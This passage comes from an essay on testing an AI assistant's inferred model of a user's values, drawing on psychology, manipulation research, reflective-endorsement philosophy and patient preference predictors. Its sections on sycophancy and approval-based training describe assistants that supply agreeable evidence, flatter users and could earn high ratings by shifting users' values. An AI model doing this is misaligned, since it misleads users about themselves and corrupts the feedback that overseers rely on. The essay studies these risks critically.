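2. Without that insight, the neurosis cannot be overcome.
3. This patient overcame his neurosis in analysis.
4. Therefore, the analyst's interpretations were correct.

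Grünbaum thought the strategy brilliant and agreed that the conclusion follows, but he rejected the premise that recovery requires insight. Some patients recover without treatment, as Freud conceded, and other therapies seem to work at least as well as analysis. A patient's recovery therefore doesn't show that the interpretations were true, since the patient may have improved because of an expectation of improving.

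Early on, Freud and his colleague Josef Breuer tried to rule out such a placebo effect. They observed that each symptom disappeared separately, when the patient recalled the event behind it, whereas general suggestion should have removed them all at once. Grünbaum answered that the analyst visibly looked for a particular memory behind each symptom and so could have suggested each cure separately. Freud later found that even his best results could vanish if his relationship with the patient soured.

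That left the patient's own testimony after a successful analysis. Grünbaum relied on Nisbett and Wilson, who had argued that people explain themselves with theories from their culture. A patient who has spent years with an analyst can draw on the analyst's theories. So the analyst's influence could have produced both the patient's agreement with the interpretations and the cure. In *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, Grünbaum (1986) concluded that clinical data tend to be artifacts of the analyst's "self-fulfilling expectations", and that any real support would have to come from well-designed studies outside the clinic. He did not conclude that every interpretation patients accepted was false.

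*The "Tally Argument" and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* disputes Grünbaum's reading of Freud, arguing that Freud was not committed to so extreme a view. Jane Flax objected that all observation depends on theory, so all data are contaminated in Grünbaum's sense. Von Eckardt defends him by distinguishing between interpreting evidence in the light of a theory and using the theory in a way that changes what one is observing.

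When the assistant reads Ana's old messages with the independence account in mind, it may misread them, but the messages stay the same and somebody else can reread them. Once it tells her the account, hearing it partly shapes her later messages and choices. Evidence from before she was told is therefore worth more, so the assistant should record the date it told her.

Grünbaum's argument also applies to good outcomes. If Ana takes up freelancing on the assistant's advice and is much happier, the reason may be that she got away from her manager. The comparison with Freud is limited, though, because his constructions concerned past causes, which a patient's belief can't alter, whereas believing the assistant's account can change what Ana cares about from now on.

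### False reports about one's own opinions

Choice-blindness researchers have tested whether people's preferences change to match a false report of them. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of faces, then to choose again between the same pairs. People who had been shown the face they rejected as if they had chosen it, and accepted it as their choice, became more likely to pick that face the second time.

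Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2013) did something similar with politics in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*. During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, they asked 162 people about issues that divided the two main coalitions. They secretly altered some answers so that the total favoured the other side, then asked people to explain the answers. Participants detected no more than 22% of the alterations, and 92% accepted the altered total. Afterwards, 48% were open to switching coalitions, although this includes people who were already undecided. Ordinary polls put the share of possible switchers at 10% at most.

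*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Hall and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these changes last. The 140 participants corrected only about half of the altered answers, and their opinions were still shifted a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given arguments for the altered answers than among those who had only confirmed them. The result held up in a second experiment with 232 people.

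Political opinions are much closer to values than taste in faces is, so this is probably the best evidence that a false account can change what it describes. It also suggests that a natural way of checking with Ana could do harm. If the assistant asks, "Does that sound right? Can you tell me more about why independence matters to you?", she will supply the arguments herself. But the experiments changed single answers, and a week is much shorter than a career.

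### Talking to an AI about oneself

An AI might also influence how people see themselves without describing them. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), 92 Americans rated themselves on 20 traits from 0 to 100%, chatted with GPT-4o for an average of nine minutes, and rated themselves again. The researchers also had GPT-4o fill in the same scale 100 times and used its average answers as a measure of its personality. Half of the participants, chosen at random, discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the other half discussed topics such as why cats are popular on the internet.

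After personal conversations, people's self-ratings were closer to the AI's. The total distance over the 20 traits fell from 4.19 to 3.83, where 1 is the full length of one scale, so the average drop per trait was a little under two percentage points. After impersonal conversations, the distance fell by less than half as much, which could have been chance. Participants in the personal group also became slightly more like one another, and 72% of them said they noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

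The experiment randomised the topic but not the AI's personality, so it doesn't show that a gloomier chatbot would have moved people the other way. A pleasant talk about one's dreams might make anybody feel more cheerful, which would look like movement towards a cheerful chatbot. Ratings also changed by almost eight points per trait on average, counting moves in either direction, so most of the movement wasn't towards the AI. The study measured traits rather than values, and did so straight after the chat. Someone can see herself as more outgoing without caring any more about company. The study is a reason to look for such effects in assistants that people talk to every day, but it is weak evidence that they would be large.

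### How well AI persuades people of falsehoods

AI systems may be able to persuade people of a wrong account about as well as a right one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued either for it or against it. With a version whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.7 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o had much the same effect.

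The truth had some advantage, in that shifts of 40 points or more were twice as common when the AI argued against the conspiracy (16% of people, compared with 8%). But participants thought the AI promoting the conspiracy made better arguments, gave them more new information and was more collaborative. This may be partly because it was supporting something they already half believed. An assistant does the same when it offers Ana a flattering explanation that she has considered herself.

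Costello and colleagues also found two remedies. A second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 17.7 points, to below its starting level, and instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. Both remedies would probably work less well for values, because an assistant can argue for the wrong account of Ana by quoting only genuine messages, whereas a case for a conspiracy theory usually needs some false claims.

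Experience might teach people to distrust an assistant that is often wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. In one experiment with 420 students, the AI was either right in all of the first four discussions or wrong in all four. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer the student had given. Students were, on average, 95% sure of these answers.

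| Students who changed to the wrong answer | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| Never told the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

The table covers only students who had real conversations, not those who saw just a one-line hint. The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance, so without feedback, consistently bad advice did not protect the students. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students noticed that the unreliable AI was wrong more often, but they were just as likely to follow it on the last question.

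These were factual questions, and Ana knows far more about herself than most students know about physics. Confidence also helped somewhat. On the first question, which students felt sure about, the AI persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. But Ana's situation resembles the bottom row, because nobody will ever tell her the correct answer about her values.

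### Evidence chosen to agree

An assistant can mislead Ana without making false claims or trying to persuade her. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a perfectly rational person who tells a chatbot her current guess and receives examples that fit it. She mistakes these for a fair sample and becomes more confident in her guess.

Suppose Ana thinks the independence account and the manager account are equally likely, and that a message about enjoying solitary work is twice as likely to turn up if independence is the true reason. If she came across three such messages at random, the odds of independence would rise to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%. But if she mentioned independence and the assistant then searched a year of mail for messages that fit, it would have found three whichever account was true, so the odds should stay at 1 to 1.

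Mathematically, if the chatbot draws its examples from each person's own guess, the examples don't change the average belief in any explanation. If 60 of 100 people in Ana's position lean towards independence and 40 towards the manager, an agreeable assistant will make each of them surer of her guess. The split will still be 60 to 40, so the group will be no closer to the truth.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "each number goes up by two" learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, because it fits both rules. An AI supplied further examples over three rounds. When the examples came from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule. With ordinary GPT-5.1, given no instructions about how to choose examples, only 5.9% did, and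 participants' confidence rose about as much as it did with an AI told to be sycophantic.

The number puzzle reveals an error in how people reason from selected examples. That error is relevant here, even though the puzzle has nothing to do with what people care about, because an account of Ana's reasons is also a guess that somebody checks against examples. Ana may even start to live by a wrong guess about herself and so produce real evidence for it, which makes her case worse in one respect than the puzzle, where the rule about even numbers stays the same whatever the players believe.

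### Why training on approval favours accounts that people accept

Developers don't have to intend any of this for it to happen. Suppose that raters prefer the independence account to the manager account in 60 of 100 comparisons because it is more flattering, which amounts to a gap of 0.41 points between their scores. Training then typically rewards a model for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the odds of one answer over another end up as

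new odds = old odds × exp(gap / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.25, the odds grow about fivefold. A model that used to offer both accounts equally often would offer the flattering one about 84% of the time. Whether Ana was avoiding her manager doesn't enter into the calculation at all.

Some evidence suggests that people do reward such answers. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which people rated agreeable responses as better. In these experiments, brief talks with an agreeable AI also made people more certain of their views and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. In the study by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion.

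A developer might try to avoid merely polite approval by asking users a month later whether the AI's account of their values was right. The delay would give users time to recognize a wrong account. But it would also reward accounts that users' values had changed to match during that month, so a model could earn high ratings by changing its users instead of understanding them.

### An experiment on disclosure

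A randomised experiment could measure how much an account changes people's values. Researchers would first record each participant's values twice, a few weeks apart, using ratings, written reasons and separating questions. An AI would then write an account of each participant's values. A random third of participants would read their own account, a third would read an equally polished and flattering foil, and a third would read nothing. Several weeks later, everyone would answer again. No such experiment on accounts of people's values seems to have appeared. In the month-long chatbot study, for instance, all 20 participants saw the AI's results, so there was no comparison group.

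Recording values twice before the disclosure matters because it shows which concerns were already firm. The three histories should then look different:

| | Discovered | Made definite | Acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices before disclosure | Already fit the account | Waver between recordings | Fit another account, or none |
| Weeks after reading the AI's account | Same choices, new explanation | Steadier choices that fit it | Choices shift towards it |
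| Weeks after reading a foil | Little change | Change only if the foil is close to what they felt | Choices shift towards the foil |

The group that reads nothing shows how much people's answers drift without an account. Comparing the other two groups shows whether it matters that the account is about the right person. If foils change people's answers as much as the AI's own accounts do, later agreement with the AI is almost no evidence that it inferred their values correctly.

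The experiment would need roughly 330 people in each group, or about a thousand in all, to detect a standardised effect of 0.22, the size that Li and colleagues found for personal conversations. Using the earlier recordings to correct for differences between people could reduce this number considerably. The foils also raise an ethical problem, because researchers would have to leave people with a false account of themselves for weeks, whereas the conspiracy study corrected its falsehoods within the same session. Researchers could use only mild foils and warn everyone that their account might be wrong, though the warning would probably weaken the effect they want to measure.

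Ana can run a small version alone. She rates how much she cares about 20 things, and the assistant rates how much it thinks she cares about each, without showing her the results. She then sees ten of its ratings, chosen at random. A month later she rates all 20 things again. If her ratings have moved towards the assistant's on the ten she saw but not on the others, reading them probably changed her answers. With 20 items she would notice only a fairly large effect, and a change in her ratings would not show that she had started to live differently.

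### When change is welcome

People's values often change through conversations with friends, therapists and teachers, and many of these changes are for the better. If Ana has felt vaguely bad about shared work for years and the assistant helps her see that she wants to be able to rely on people, she has gained something. An assistant could hardly talk about people's values without ever influencing them. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several criteria for distinguishing this kind of help from manipulation.

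One criterion is whether the AI influences the person openly. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Ana could apply this by asking whether the account would still move her if she knew how the assistant had arrived at it. It probably would if the assistant told her, "You turned down all four options, and here are two other explanations," but not if it told her, "I chose this explanation because users tend to like it." The philosopher John Christman looks at how a person came to have a desire, and asks whether that person would have resisted the process if they had paid attention to it.

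*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers covertness together with incentives, intent and harm. Incentives are especially useful for judging an AI because they can be assessed without settling whether it has intentions. If its training rewarded it for approval, it had an incentive to change Ana, whether or not it planned to. But an influence can be open, harmless and free of bad incentives and still rest on a mistake. Taylor's requirement that words be faithful to what a person already felt covers that case, and foils are a way to test whether the words meet it.

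By these criteria, acquiring a value from somebody else is fine. A friend may openly persuade Ana to care about the climate without either of them pretending that she always did. The assistant could be just as open by suggesting independence as something she might come to care about, instead of reporting it as the reason for her last four refusals.

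## Would you still endorse the account if you knew more and had longer to think?

The assistant could openly suggest that Ana put independence first, and she might agree at once. But she would be agreeing at the end of a tiring year, while still believing that the senior post paid less than it did. After two weeks of proper sleep and a look at the contract, she might answer differently. Counterfactual endorsement is what a person would approve of under better conditions like these. It is an attractive standard for a value model because it corrects Ana's mistakes without imposing somebody else's idea of a good life in place of her own concerns. But testers can't observe what a rested and informed Ana would say, so they have to approximate it.

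### Advice from a better-informed self

The philosopher Peter Railton proposed one of the best-known versions of this idea. On his account, a person's good is what they would want themselves to pursue if they considered their situation while "fully and vividly informed" and free of errors in reasoning. The informed self advises the actual one, and may recommend something it doesn't need itself. A fully informed Ana would already know how the director treats his staff, so she wouldn't need a trial week at the new company. But she would recommend one to the actual Ana, who doesn't know.

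In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned a similar idea into a goal for machines. He proposed that an advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they would like to be, as far as their wishes converge. The LessWrong Wiki's entry of the same name gives an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should give him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

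Ana's mistake about the salary, like Fred's mistake about the box, can be corrected with one fact. Whether she should keep disliking dependence is a harder question, because no single fact would settle it and people who think about such things for years still disagree.

Defenders of ideal-adviser theories usually hold that the adviser's response makes something good for the person, according to a passage quoted in *Against Utilitarianism*, a post about a critic of these theories. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that Yudkowsky's proposal is less ambitious, because it only tries to approximate the good. An approximation can also be enough for a test of Ana's value model. Her answers when she is rested and informed can be better evidence than her earlier ones, even if more reflection might still change her mind.

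### Can anybody be fully informed?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubted that one person could hold all the relevant information. Descriptions don't fully convey what some lives are like, so the adviser would have to experience them, and the experiences would interfere with one another. Sobel's example is an Amish person who doesn't know what other lives society offers. An adviser who remembers dozens of other lives can't experience Amish life as that person does. She could forget each life before starting the next, but she would then have to remember them all at once, and might not stay sane. Sobel also worried that such an adviser might find the actual person's life so limited that she would recommend death.

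Connie Rosati's 1995 objections also concern the adviser's authority. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Full information could change someone's personality so much that this connection breaks. If Ana had lived through a hundred careers, she might find logistics unbearably dull, but that would be no reason for the actual Ana to give it up.

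Even an ordinary later self may lack authority over your present values. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who wants to give his wealth to the revolution but will value comfort when he is older. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, use this case to ask which set of values should guide him now. The older man has more experience, but that hardly makes him the better judge of what the young man values.

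In reply, *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes simulating many versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. No single version would have to hold all the information, but somebody would still have to choose the voting rules. Other defenders argue that an adviser could work from an abstract model of each life without living it, or that a theory of a person's good may reasonably give vague answers. There may be no exact fact about which job is best for Ana, just as nobody can say exactly how many grains make a heap.

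The best reply to the objection about authority is in Yudkowsky's definition, under which people's wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Ana herself would decide which changes count as improvements. She might accept more sleep and a look at the contract but reject any procedure that made her indifferent to her friends. This doesn't fully solve the philosophical problem, because her choice of conditions could be ill-informed. But for a test, she only needs to name some modest conditions in advance and agree that her answer under them should count for more.

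### Three ways to approximate better conditions

The most direct method is to create those conditions. A tester records Ana's answer, gives her the contract, arranges a talk with the director, waits until she has had a holiday and asks again. The tester should also repeat a few questions that these changes shouldn't affect, to see how much her answers vary anyway. This method works well for missing facts and tiredness, but it can't show what she would think after five years of freelancing.

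Ana's past reversals are a second source of evidence. Suppose she took back six of her refusals last year, and had sent five of those six after nine in the evening. If she sent only a third of all her refusals that late, she seems to stand by her evening refusals less often than the others. Her choices alone couldn't show whether her evening decisions were errors or a real change of taste, but her reversals suggest that at least some were errors.

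But when Ana judges her choice later, she is answering a different question from the one she faced at the time. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish what a person's future self would choose if she could come back and decide from what that future self is glad to have happened. A year into freelancing, Ana might be glad she took the contract, even though she would have chosen the senior post if she had been rested and informed on the day.

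Her choice may also shape how she later judges it. Wilkinson and colleagues call preferences self-reinforcing if choosing any of the options makes the person more likely to approve of that option afterwards. If Ana would love whichever job she chose, freelancing or the senior post, after a year of doing it, her satisfaction doesn't show that she made the better choice. Preferences can also be self-negating, meaning that the person tends to regret whichever option she chose.

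The evidence can also be one-sided. Wilkinson and colleagues base their discussion on Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant, later accepted one, and said at 18 that she was glad she had changed her mind. If she had kept refusing and died, nobody could have learned whether she would have come to regret it. Ana's record has a similar but milder gap, because she knows how the jobs she took turned out but not the ones she declined.

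A third method is to randomly assign comparable people to reflect or not. Suppose 200 people each read an AI's account of their values, and a random half then spend a month on an agreed programme of information and discussion. If 55% of those who reflected still endorse their accounts at the end of the month, compared with 70% of the others, reflection lowered endorsement by about 15 points. Giving some people foils would show whether reflection also helps them tell a right account from a wrong one. This method measures an average, so it could show that such accounts often fail on reflection without showing whether Ana's would.

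### A sealed forecast

An assistant that claims to know what Ana would endorse on reflection should be able to predict it. A tester could check this with a sealed forecast:

1. **Design.** Someone with no stake in the assistant's success writes down what Ana will read, whom she will talk to, how long she will have and what the final question will be. Ana agrees to the plan.
2. **Forecast.** The assistant sees the plan and Ana's present answer, and records a probability for each answer she could give at the end. The tester keeps the forecast from Ana and from everyone who will talk to her, since seeing it could change her answer.
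3. **Reflection.** Ana goes through the programme without the assistant.
4. **Comparison.** She answers the question, and the tester opens the forecast.

It matters that other people design and run the programme. If the assistant chose the reading, it could make its own forecast come true.

The final question should ask for more than general approval, so that the person can think through the consequences of saying yes. It might be, "When a job offer comes in, should your assistant put your independence ahead of promotion?"

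As with ordinary held-out prediction, the score needs a baseline, and the natural one is to predict that nobody will change their mind. Suppose 100 people go through such a programme and 20 end up with a different answer. Predicting no change for everyone would be right 80 times. An assistant that correctly picks out 12 of the 20, but wrongly expects a change from five of the others, would be right 87 times. Only the seven extra correct predictions are evidence of insight into how reflection affects particular people.

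Even that insight might not be about values. The assistant may have noticed that Ana tends to side with whoever spoke last, and predicted her answer from the programme's timetable. The tester can guard against this by randomising the order of the arguments after the assistant has made its forecast.

Suppose half the participants hear the case for independence first and the other half hear it last, and 40% of the first group but 70% of the second end up endorsing independence. Then the answer depends on the order for at least 30% of people. A forecast made before the order is randomly assigned can be right about those people only half the time, so no assistant could score more than 85% on this question.

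Such a difference may mean that the programme was too short, in which case the difference should shrink if people get another month and hear each argument again. If it doesn't shrink, reflection of this kind gives some people no single answer, and an account that ranks independence above promotion for them is overstated. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this by relying on extrapolated wishes only where they converge. Ana's assistant could follow the same rule by asking her about each offer instead of assuming a ranking. If different people end in different places, that is no cause for concern, because they may simply value different things.

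### Asking people which value is wiser

Nobody seems to have published a sealed forecast of which accounts of their own values individuals will endorse, but researchers have tried to elicit values that people endorse on reflection. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman take coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to be the most popular view of what an AI should optimise. They object that it treats people as black boxes whose wishes a machine must simulate, and propose asking people instead.

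The study's 500 participants were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and discussed with GPT-4 what the chatbot should consider in replying. If a participant answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. It then asked what the participant pays attention to when making such a choice.

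The answers went onto a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The list leaves out anything that matters only as a means. If someone is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, the list would include "can we talk closely there?" but not "is it open?" Listing what to attend to makes vague words more specific. One card about honesty might list doubts about one's own evidence, and another might list whether one's words feel true to oneself. A card for Ana would have to specify whether "independence" means choosing her own hours or never waiting for a colleague, and she could reject one meaning without rejecting the other.

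So that participants could compare the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count the new value as wiser if someone who chooses by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value shows what really mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. If a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values in a network they call a moral graph. They then ranked the values with PageRank, a method first used for web pages, which gives a value more credit if people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values.

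A typical participant took 15 minutes to complete the process, which produced 85 values and 100 arrows overall. Only one small set of judgements ran in a circle. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. In the abortion case, "informed autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This suggests that people can recognise a value that grew out of experience they lack, although the evidence is one value in one case.

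The stories are the weak point because GPT-4 chose which value each person started with and wrote the change to look like a gain in wisdom. The near-absence of cycles may therefore partly reflect GPT-4's consistency. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. This could be tested by showing half the readers an equally good story in which the person moves the other way. If those readers also call the change a gain in wisdom, their approval depends more on the storytelling than on the values.

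Judging a fictional person is also easier than changing one's own mind. Ana could agree that someone in a story became wiser by learning to rely on colleagues, and still not want to do it herself. To find out what she endorses, a tester would have to ask her about her own card, and ask again months later.

### What deliberation does to opinions

Deliberative polling does much more to give people information and time to think. The political scientist James Fishkin developed it at Stanford to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to consider it properly. Organisers poll a random sample, give participants balanced reading, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. Good designs also poll a control group that doesn't deliberate, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which adds that disagreement sometimes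 rises after deliberation and sometimes falls. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that participants can choose only among options fixed in advance. If the organisers leave out something a participant cares about, the results won't include it, even if the group discusses it.

Talking with an AI would be a much cheaper way to help someone reflect than a deliberative poll. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether it has similar effects. They took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls and assigned 4,088 people to discuss either some of the proposals or travel with one of six AI models. Proposals that had gained support in the original polls also tended to gain support among people who discussed them with an AI. There was no such pattern among people who discussed travel.

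In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but after the AI conversations it was practically unchanged. The overall spread of opinions grew slightly after the AI conversations, though not by significantly more than in the control group. One likely reason for the difference between the two methods is that people in a deliberative poll have to answer others who disagree with them, while each participant here talked alone with an AI. A ten-minute chatbot conversation may give people the same information as a poll without giving them the same reasons to reconsider.

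### Can an AI predict where deliberation will lead?

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a forecast. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each of six language models, Jang and colleagues created 498 AI agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey. The agents matched the deliberating panel in initial opinions, sex and age. They read summaries of both sides' arguments and discussed them in groups of six. The table shows the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who took a side.

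| Stage | Real panel | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 29–89% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34–63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31–49% |

All six models ended with a majority for stopping construction, although the real panel wanted to resume it. Their final shares were off by 10 to 29 points. Predicting no change from the first survey would have been off by about two points.

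The agents did change their minds, but apparently not because of what the others said. When each agent saw only its own earlier contributions, the final shares differed from those of the real discussions by at most nine points. In another test, each agent read an argument against its own position. When the argument was labelled as the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides. Agents switched less often when it was attributed to a fellow participant than when it was attributed to nobody. In separate simulations on other policy questions, agents changed sides much less often when their starting position was restated in one line. A tester should therefore be wary if an assistant simulates Ana's reflection and reports where she ended up, because a small change to the prompt could produce a different result.

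The test was hard because each agent's profile contained only five facts (age, sex, province, occupation and party), and a few rounds of text are a poor substitute for three days of talks and expert questioning. The organisers also didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so we can't tell whether many real participants changed sides in opposite directions, which would have had little effect on the total. An assistant with a year of Ana's messages might do better, but it would have to show this by predicting her views more accurately than a forecast that she won't change her mind.

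### Deciding for patients who can't answer

Doctors face a version of this problem with patients who can't make their own decisions. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that this is true of between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital when an important decision is due. In many countries a relative must then try to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgement. Patients can leave instructions in an advance directive, but most don't, and existing directives are often too vague to help.

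Relatives are not very good at predicting what a patient would want. In a systematic review that Funer and Hempeler cite, they were wrong in about a third of hypothetical cases. Wilkinson and colleagues cite another study in which relatives were right only a little over half the time about whether a patient would want to take part in research. The patient's values matter most when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. In those cases, relatives do only slightly better than chance, according to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024).

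Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want such a tool to play a part if they were incapacitated. Critics objected that a prediction based on other people ignores the patient's own reasons, even when it is correct.

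Earp and colleagues responded with a personalised version, the P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records, questionnaires and answers from relatives. Patients could also make difficult trade-offs in advance, perhaps in a game on their phones. The P4 would then estimate which treatment the patient would want, how they would want the decision made and how certain they would be.

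### Evidence or a plausible guess

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if the patient's record contains good evidence of what she wanted, her family and doctors could read it directly. If it doesn't, the model will still answer, but it will rely on patterns from other people while sounding like the patient.

Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose a month earlier Alice had written to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A P4 might correctly predict that she wouldn't want life support, but the message also shows when she wrote it, to whom and how seriously. If she had never mentioned anything relevant, the P4 might predict just as confidently that she wants to live.

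Marchegiani thinks the most realistic case is a record of conflicting statements. For years, Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support, and she often repeated this view to her family. Recently she told a friend that she had doubts, which she hid from her family. A model that learns from how often statements occur would probably reproduce the older view. Marchegiani instead proposes a retrieval tool that would quote Alice's relevant statements on both sides, with dates and sources. She acknowledges that this would expose more private material. It would also leave the family to interpret the statements.

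The dilemma is convincing for the two extremes, but it leaves out records that contain many weak clues. Suppose that Alice never wrote about life support, but five things in her record, such as how she spoke of her grandfather's last months, are each 1.5 times as likely if she would refuse it as if she would accept it. If the clues are independent and both answers seemed equally likely at first, the odds that she would refuse are about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. No single message is strong evidence of this, so someone reading the messages one by one might miss it.

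Marchegiani could answer that each of those ratios comes from knowledge of other people, so the conclusion isn't really based on Alice's own values. But relatives reason the same way when they have no explicit statement from the patient. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether using knowledge of other people to interpret evidence about a patient respects that patient. Marchegiani's retrieval tool also leaves the final judgement to the relatives, who are often wrong. They might do better if they saw the right messages, and a trial could test this.

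Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answered a similar worry from earlier critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, which appeared a month before Marchegiani's paper. They regard the tendency to fall back on general patterns as a technical problem, since developers can change how strongly fine-tuning affects a model. They add that a P4 could cite its reasons, such as a dated email, for relatives to examine. Citations would partly address the concern about hidden sources, but a model can also cite a real email that had little to do with its prediction. Their strongest argument is that relatives, who are consulted in present practice, also guess, and that some patients have no relatives to ask.

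Both sides overstate one piece of evidence. Marchegiani writes that Park and colleagues' digital twins inferred preferences correctly 84% of the time, and the 2026 reply suggests that 85% accuracy would far exceed that of most relatives. Those figures are relative to how often participants repeated their own answers, and giving everyone the most common answer also scores well on that scale. The reply also mentions a medical prototype that used a different kind of machine learning and reached up to 70.6% accuracy, about as good as typical relatives or slightly better. That figure should also be compared with a baseline, such as the score for predicting the most common choice for every patient.

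Funer and Hempeler argue that an advance directive is the patient's own decision, so following it respects her authority in a way that acting on a prediction of her wishes does not, however accurate the prediction is. They would therefore put at least as much effort into using AI to help people write directives while they still can.

### Testing on people who can still answer

Earp and colleagues propose to validate a P4 on people who can still make decisions. Researchers would ask them what they would want in hypothetical medical situations and compare their answers with predictions from relatives, the P4 and other methods. Researchers could also use earlier records to predict the preferences of patients who are close to losing capacity, then check the predictions with those who recover. A recovered patient's answer is weaker evidence, because the illness may have changed what she wants.

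The same trial could test Marchegiani's dilemma. Some relatives would decide unaided and others after reading statements found by a retrieval tool. Researchers would then delete every explicit statement about the treatment from the records and run the P4 again. If relatives who read the retrieved statements did as well as the P4 on the full records, the P4 would be unnecessary when such statements exist. If the P4 did no better on the reduced records than a prediction from age, sex and background, it would also be unhelpful when they don't. If it clearly did better, the weaker clues left in the records would have helped it predict.

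But the designers don't want the P4 to predict every actual choice. In their example, a patient refuses intravenous drugs only because of a morbid fear of needles, and they think a P4 should recommend the drugs if they fit the patient's deeper values. A trial that scores predictions against people's immediate answers would count that recommendation as an error. Researchers should therefore ask participants twice, first straight away and again after they have talked to a doctor and had some weeks to think. They should keep the P4's forecast of the second answer sealed until then.

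Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a related tool, the digital life model, which would simulate how a person's outlook might change in different futures. They suggest trying it first on lower-stakes predictions, such as how someone will react to exam results or the outcome of a job application. People can report those reactions within weeks, and a wrong forecast does little harm. Ana's assistant could likewise start by forecasting which of her small refusals she will regret by the end of the month.

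## Can several imperfect tests, or other AIs, make up for one another?

Even if the assistant forecast Ana's small regrets well, that would still be imperfect evidence, like her choices, her answers to separating questions and her approval. Psychologists have long had to combine imperfect evidence, because they can't check much of what they measure against a known answer either. For example, nobody can look up how prone to anxiety a person really is and compare it with her score on an anxiety test.

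### Validating a measure without an answer key

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a test of a "construct", an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that psychologists assume people have and that should show in their scores. The psychologist first sets out a network of claims that connect the construct to things anyone can observe, then checks the predictions that follow from it.

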